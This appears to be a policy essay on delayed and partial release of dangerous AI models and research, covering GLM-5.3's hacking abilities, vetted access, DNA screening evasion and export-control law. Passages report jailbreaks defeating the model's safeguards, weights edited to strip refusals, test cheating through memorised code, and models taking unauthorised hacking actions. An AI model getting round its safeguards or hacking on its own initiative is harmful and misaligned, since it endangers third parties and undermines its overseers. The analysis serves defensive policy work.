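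Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, writing on X that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." On the day of the announcement, it published a ledger of flaws people had found with its GLM models and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

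The Italian technology site noze examined the ledger four days later. Its article *GLM-5.3* reports that 1,097 of the flaws were rated critical or high. Details of only 53 flaws were public, and the other 2,383 were still under embargo. The company Clouditera Security had submitted 56% of the findings, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University another 13%. Some defenders had evidently been using Z.ai's models well before the two weeks began, though not necessarily GLM-5.3.

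Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline, according to noze. The delay had lasted 11 days. Hugging Face's page for the model later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. That count includes automated and repeated downloads, but the model has still spread too widely to be realistically withdrawn.

### Whether two weeks was enough

The answer depends on what the time was for. Z.ai said it was for testing the model and improving its controls, and a team with full access can learn a lot about a model in two weeks. But no major outside assessment was public before the weights came out. CAISI, the US testing centre, published its findings 23 days after the release, and Anthropic published its own after 35 days. If either had found something alarming enough to justify withholding the weights, it would have been too late to do so.

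Two weeks was far too short a time for fixing software. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Dahlman (2026) mentions that the lists where people share unpublished flaws in open-source software accept embargoes of at most 14 days. That limit suits companies that only need to package a fix for a flaw somebody already understands, but maintainers who have to understand the flaw and write the fix usually get longer. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large projects, wrote in the same discussion that they allow up to 90 days, as Project Zero did, and that their processes were still "bursting at the seams".

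By 2 November, Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 patches, or roughly three a day counting from April, when its main bug-finding programme began. At that rate, maintainers would have fixed about 33 flaws during Z.ai's 11-day delay, and would need more than two years to fix the 2,436 flaws on its ledger.

This comparison is crude because the pace also depended on how quickly Anthropic sent its reports, and because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Still, the estimate would have to be off by a factor of about 70 for 11 days to be enough. Even then, users would need time to install the patches.

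Some maintainers doubt that secrecy helps with flaws found by AI. Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any such flaw, and to stop handling these flaws in private. In May, Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer in the same discussion, wrote that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that run the internet's address system seemed to agree. If they are right, attackers with older models could already have found many of the flaws on Z.ai's ledger, and holding back GLM-5.3 for longer would not have kept those flaws secret.

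That argument applies better to finding flaws than to exploiting them, because GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as its successor at finding them but less than half as good at exploiting them. A longer delay would have kept the successor from attackers who couldn't get help from a closed model, and maintainers could have used the time to patch the most serious flaws. This benefit might not have lasted the full 90 days, since another company could have released a comparable open model first.

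### What testers found after the release

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 within days, warning that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI thought the alarm might exceed the threat, citing a joint American and British test in July of another open model, Kimi K3. In 41 exploit tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

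Anthropic's tests of the new model soon undercut that reassurance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published them on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for Chrome's engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic in April had considered too dangerous to sell, succeeded in 56. The difference could be due to chance.

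On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Anthropic also had researchers work with the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read a victim's files when the victim opened a malicious web page. A smaller version of the model built an exploit from two published flaws with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing.

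Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic then altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, and the model kept most of its normal ability. The two weeks Z.ai spent strengthening controls therefore did more to protect its own service than to protect anyone else.

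Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but it acknowledges in its report that the model can also help defenders, and other testers broadly agree with its assessment of the model's ability. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far, but placed it about four months behind the leading American systems. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks on computer networks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

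Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. The model had seen many of the original programs in training, and remembered code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the correct version of a program can spot the altered line by comparison, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that has been in the program from the start. The new flaws that Anthropic's researchers found are better evidence that GLM-5.3 can find real flaws.

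Coverage of GLM-5.3 through October describes tests and simulations, but no real attacks that investigators had traced to the model. We can infer little about harm from this, because misuse of a downloaded model is hard to detect. The benefits are hard to trace too. Z.ai's ledger records flaws that people found using its models, but an entry does not mean that anybody has installed a patch.

### Vetted access to the strongest closed models

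On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It instead offered the model to trusted defenders through its Project Glasswing programme. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, by Anthropic's count.

Anthropic later made this a standing arrangement with two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against use for hacking and is open to ordinary customers, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. This is close to what Shevlane proposed, because the companies can lift a restriction for one customer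 without giving anybody a copy of the model.

Vetting always admits some attackers and rejects some honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply to use a company's model, 20 of them are fronts for attackers, and the company's checks reject 90% of the fronts and 5% of the honest applicants. The company would admit two fronts and turn away 499 honest applicants. Because it hosts the model, it can still close the two fronts' accounts if it notices what they are doing.

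The effect of vetting on the 499 honest applicants is more serious than it looks. A large bank can prove its identity and has staff to complete the forms, but much of the world's software depends on volunteers who may have no organisation behind them. The company also chooses its own criteria, and may favour customers and allies over competitors or foreign researchers. Z.ai avoided these problems by letting anyone use GLM-5.3 without asking, including both software maintainers and attackers.

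Vetting also stops working once somebody else releases a similar model. GLM-5.3's weights came out 140 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Until then, approved defenders had this level of ability and the public had no open equivalent. That was a much longer head start than Z.ai's 11 days, but Anthropic did not control its length, and it was too short for maintainers to patch most of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found.

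The strongest restricted models are still more capable than open ones. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 simulated attacks, compared with 3 of 13 for GLM-5.3. However, The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the two sets of tests were not identical. Vetted defenders can therefore start work on the next group of flaws while open models catch up with the last one.

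### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. His essay gives two reasons for holding models back. The company's misuse classifiers, filters that detect harmful requests, did not yet meet the standard he thought more capable models required. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it improved its monitoring, because the model might take unauthorised actions such as hacking.

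News reports disagree about how long the pause will last. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says that the company postponed the release by six weeks. A CNN report carried by Scripps News says that the six weeks apply to training the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January, and gives no end date for the pause on releases. Amodei's own words fit the CNN report better, since he tied the end of the pause to a condition rather than a date, writing that it would continue "until we can improve our misuse classifiers".

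It is better to delay a release until the developer meets a condition than until a set date, provided that somebody can tell when the condition has been met. Z.ai set a date and released the weights early, without publishing a test that the model had to pass. Anthropic has said what it needs to improve, but it decides for itself when it has improved enough. Outside evaluators now have "employee-like access" to its models, so they may be able to judge whether the company keeps to its own standard, though they can't necessarily stop a release.

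Anthropic's shares had begun trading only on 19 November, and Amodei called the delays costly. A company with new shareholders has some reason to keep such delays short. It also has a reason to exaggerate the power of its unreleased product, as critics accused OpenAI of doing in 2019.

None of the options for partial release deals with Amodei's second reason. A model that may break into other people's computers on its own initiative can do so from the developer's own servers before any customer uses it. Checking customers' identities wouldn't have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. Anthropic responded by restricting internal use and waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors. It is also building new computing systems to protect its model weights from theft.

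### Fixing DNA screening before publishing

Partial release has worked better in one biological case. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft began the Paraphrase Project to test whether AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a harmful protein so that the software no longer recognised it.

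Working only on computers, Wittmann and colleagues produced more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2025). Many variants got through. The researchers privately told the makers of the software and helped them write patches before publishing anything. Afterwards the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that looked most likely to work.

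Since nobody made the proteins, it is uncertain how many of the variants would have been dangerous, including the 3% that the patched programs still missed. The patches also don't help if a DNA company doesn't screen its orders. But only a handful of software makers had to act, and they were easy to find and could protect all of their customers. The flaws on Z.ai's ledger, by contrast, were spread over 269 projects with separate maintainers.

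The researchers withheld some material even after the patches. The paper describes the weakness and the repair only in general terms. The data and code are held by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, which sorts them into tiers by how dangerous they are. Scientists who want access must explain who they are and why they need it, and those IBBIS approves sign an agreement on how they will use the material. Microsoft paid for the arrangement to continue, and it includes rules for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous and for passing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

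IBBIS vets who receives the data, a job that no organisation would take on during the bird flu dispute. It is the kind of neutral third party that Keim proposed after the botulinum dispute. Unlike customers of a hosted AI model, its approved users hold copies, which they could still leak. The stakes are lower than they were for bird flu. The protein design tools were already free to download, so an attacker who is refused the data could attempt the same work himself, but screening software would now catch most of the results.

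## Can governments restrict release, and does it work?

Microsoft's researchers, Z.ai and Anthropic decided for themselves how long to wait and whom to trust. A government needs legal power over publication to stop a developer that doesn't want to wait. The US government has tried to use such power against a magazine, a student's encryption program and, in June 2026, a commercial AI model.

### The H-bomb article

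American courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order.

*The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb was a harder case. The journalist Howard Morland had written it using unclassified sources and interviews, but the government argued that under the Atomic Energy Act the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out. In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred the magazine from publishing the article. He reasoned that wrongly banning it would seriously harm free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear annihilation. In the virologist's formula, this means that an enormous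 H outweighed a very uncertain r.

The restraint lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a programmer who followed the case and objected to it, described the bomb's mechanism in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Wisconsin paper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* then published its article, and no appeals court decided whether the order had been lawful. The case prompted Hansen's letter, so the attempt at secrecy probably shortened T.

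### Are model weights speech?

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department treated it as a munition, so he needed an export licence to post it online. He sued, and in 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals panel held that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. They found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no adequate way to challenge their decisions in court.

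*Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000. However, another appeals court held that year that source code is protected speech.

Weights are a harder case than source code because nobody can read them. The Bernstein panel relied on programmers' use of source code to explain ideas to one another, and did not decide the status of code that only a machine can read. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Judging by Bernstein's case, those protections would include clear criteria, a deadline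 for officials and quick access to a judge.

Courts can also restrict code that counts as speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A government could defend a restriction on dangerous model weights on the same grounds. But the program continued to circulate after the ruling.

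### Classification and the Dutch export licence

NSDD-189, the 1985 directive that left the H5N1 papers free to be published, makes classification the way for the government to control federally funded fundamental research. It defines such research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. Most commercial AI models fall outside that definition, so the directive doesn't protect them. But the government could rarely use classification to restrict them, because it can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls.

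The Dutch government used export law instead. European rules require a licence to export technology for working with certain dangerous pathogens, and officials decided that sending Fouchier's paper to *Science* in Washington was an export. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, applied under protest and received a licence in April 2012. It then went to court, arguing that it had never needed one because the rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

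In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government, finding that neither exemption applied because the work had a practical aim and went beyond what was already public. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such papers need a licence. That left European virologists without a clear answer four years after Fouchier's announcement in Malta.

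American export law is more favourable to publication. It exempts information that the author has made public without restricting its further distribution, as well as manuscripts being submitted to a journal. Under the general American rule, an author in Fouchier's position would not have needed an export licence to submit the paper.

### The US control on closed weights

The exclusion for published technology shaped the first American export control on AI models. In July 2024, NTIA had advised against restricting open weights for the time being because it found too little evidence of marginal risk. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risk grew.

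In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that the control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Exporters would need a licence for every destination unless an exception applied.

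*The open weight paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, calls the control largely symbolic, partly because it excluded any model whose weights were "published". A company might need a licence to send its weights privately to a foreign partner, but it could put the same weights on the internet without one. The exclusion makes little sense if the aim is to prevent misuse, but more if the aim is to prevent theft and quiet transfers to rival governments, which was closer to the rule's purpose.

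The control never had practical effect. BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and that officials should not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

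On 12 June 2026, days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access to the models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

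Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that, strictly speaking, the government had imposed a licence requirement. But Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* also describes a concern about a jailbreak, which Amazon's chief executive had apparently raised in a phone call. In the same discussion, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, explains that Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. He adds that giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export.

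| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the letter and disables both models |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts some trusted partners |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department ends the directive |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with additional safeguards |

Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* gives the date the directive ended. The other two later dates come from The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. It adds that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

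The order shows that a government can force a company to switch off a closed model within hours, and that the company can bring it back after changing its safeguards. The same order to the developer of an open model would have stopped only new downloads from the official source. The procedure had the faults that the Bernstein panel criticised, since officials acted in private, without published criteria or a judge's approval. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. People who use a model through a website receive its answers, not a copy of the model, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported.

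### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies directly to published weights. Developers of open models are exempt from some paperwork unless a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against attacks, but they do not need permission to publish it.

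The EU threshold is a tenth of the abandoned American one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the Chinese models with the most training used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but would have been below the American one.

Özcan and colleagues describe the voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply. Because a developer can't easily monitor an open model after release, the code emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and, in serious cases, order them to withdraw or recall a model. A recall would not reach private copies, and fines are a weaker threat to a foreign developer with no European business to lose.

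### China

Most of the best open models are Chinese, so China's rules matter more for open release than US rules. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or informally. The government presumably saw no unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster takes this as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors its citizens online. He thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

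Chinese regulators were reportedly already discussing limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai's other name) in July, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. On 16 October two ministries published a draft list of technologies that would need a licence to leave the country. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the list includes the weights of any model that meets one of three tests:

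- at least 10²⁶ operations of training, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached
- at least 2 trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

The third test is vague enough to cover most leading models. A company could avoid the second test by building a slightly smaller model. Weights that are already public are exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final.

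The draft also prohibits some AI outright. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, this includes AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping from its test environment and copying itself. A future open model with strong hacking skills might therefore be illegal to release.

In practice the rules could be much milder. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licences. Meanwhile, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October. If approval is routine, registration mainly gives Beijing information and a chance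 to intervene.

The Chinese draft controls the transfer of a covered model's weights but lets foreigners use the model through a website or app. The United States did the reverse in 2025 and 2026, when it exempted published weights but cut off foreigners' access to a hosted model. The Chinese approach better addresses irreversibility, because a hosted model can be switched off later. But preventing misuse is only one of the ministry's likely aims. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property.

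### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Does it restrict publishing weights? | Position |
|---|---|---|
| US control on closed weights | No | Rescinded in November 2026, never enforced |
| US licences for remote access to advanced chips | No, but it may slow the training of Chinese models | In force since 19 November |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | It sets conditions but requires no licence | In force, with fines possible since August |
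| Chinese registration of AI exports | Probably | In force since 16 October |
| Chinese licences and prohibitions | Yes, for the most advanced new models | Still a draft on 20 November |

The last date comes from Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), which also says it was still unclear which activities companies had to register. No US federal law required permission to publish weights.

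### One country's rule and another country's release

Suppose developers in three countries would publish open models with the same dangerous ability, those in country A in January, those in country B in April, and those in country C the following January.

| Who restricts release | When attackers get the ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January | None |
| Only A | April | 3 months |
| Only B | January | None |
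| A and B | The following January | 12 months |

A restriction by country B has no effect on its own, but it adds nine months to the delay if country A also restricts release. The United States is in B's position whenever a Chinese developer publishes first. Restricting American open models would then delay attackers very little, while a Chinese restriction could delay them until the next capable model came out elsewhere. Neither government has much reason to act first if it expects the other country's companies to take its own companies' customers.

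Such a delay can save lives even if nobody uses it to prepare. If the ability would add a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people, a one-year delay would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, and a three-month delay would prevent 250. But if the ability would add only a 1 in 10 million chance, a one-year delay would prevent one expected death, and the lost benefits might cause more deaths than that.

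The Fable order offers limited evidence of how foreign developers respond to restrictions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that customers anywhere could download it and run it themselves, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Within days, the city of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese company promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Lawfare treats all three as responses to the order. The advertising probably was, but the order cannot have led Z.ai to develop GLM-5.2, because the company could not have trained it in a day.

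There is no good figure for how many customers left. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Low prices explain at least some of that share.

The US government has also tried to limit domestic use of Chinese models. According to a separate Lawfare article, a defence bill ordered the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, and seven senators asked the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models, citing the earlier removal of Huawei equipment from telephone networks. Such rules can protect the government from a model with hidden flaws, but not from an attacker who runs the same model elsewhere.

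Governments also cannot rely on takedowns. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them directly with one another. Meta could not stop this even though it owned the model and had the legal right to object, so a foreign government would probably have done no better.

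### Controlling the computers

Khawam argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious one is computing power, since training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and few companies make them. An article on Just Security, another site on security law, acknowledges that controls on chipmaking equipment still cause serious delays, but questions whether controls can decide who leads in AI when people all over the world improve open models.

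The November 2026 rule uses this chokepoint. Chinese companies that could not buy American chips had been able to rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same requirement applies to a data centre abroad that later starts renting out chips it already has.

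The limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by the company's published specifications. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about two years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the largest Chinese models. The rule could therefore slow the training of new models at any one foreign data centre. It can't slow the use of existing models much, because a copy of a large model can run on a few dozen chips or fewer. It also doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies already own or make in China.

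BIS may have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it supported a bill that would have let it control remote access. Congress never passed the bill, so a court might overturn part of the rule.

Chip controls also restrict harmless models, such as a hospital's research model, as much as models trained to break into computers. They restrict companies that keep their weights private as much as companies that publish them.

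### Testing or a ban

A test before release can separate dangerous models from harmless ones, which a chip control or a ban would treat alike. Suppose companies publish 100 open models a year and two of them are dangerous. A ban stops both, along with the 98 harmless ones. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of harmless ones would stop 1.6 dangerous models and about five harmless ones in an average year. The test blocks far fewer harmless models than the ban, but it lets through a dangerous one about every two and a half years, and nobody could take that model back. Whether the test is good enough depends mainly on how many people such a model might help to kill.

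None of the main parties to the American dispute publicly supports a general ban on open weights. Amodei supports mandatory testing instead, while the industry letter's signatories also oppose other restrictions they consider premature. Özcan and colleagues would make a model's degree of openness depend on its demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Axios reported in July that American officials had considered narrower measures, such as sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation.

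A testing law can require developers either to test a model and publish the results or to pass the tests before release. Under the first kind of law, a developer can still release a dangerous model, although customers and hosting companies may refuse to use it. The second kind is a licence, and in the United States it would raise the constitutional questions that ended the encryption rules. The EU combines both approaches. Developers must test first but don't need permission to release, and the Commission can order a withdrawal afterwards, though for open weights that order may come too late.

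CAISI published its test results for GLM-5.3 within 23 days of the model's release, so a similar test beforehand might have delayed the release by only a few weeks. But CAISI had to wait until Z.ai published the weights, because no American law could make a Chinese company hand them over first. China's registration system could let officials in Beijing test models before release, although the published rules are about exports and do not yet require a safety test.
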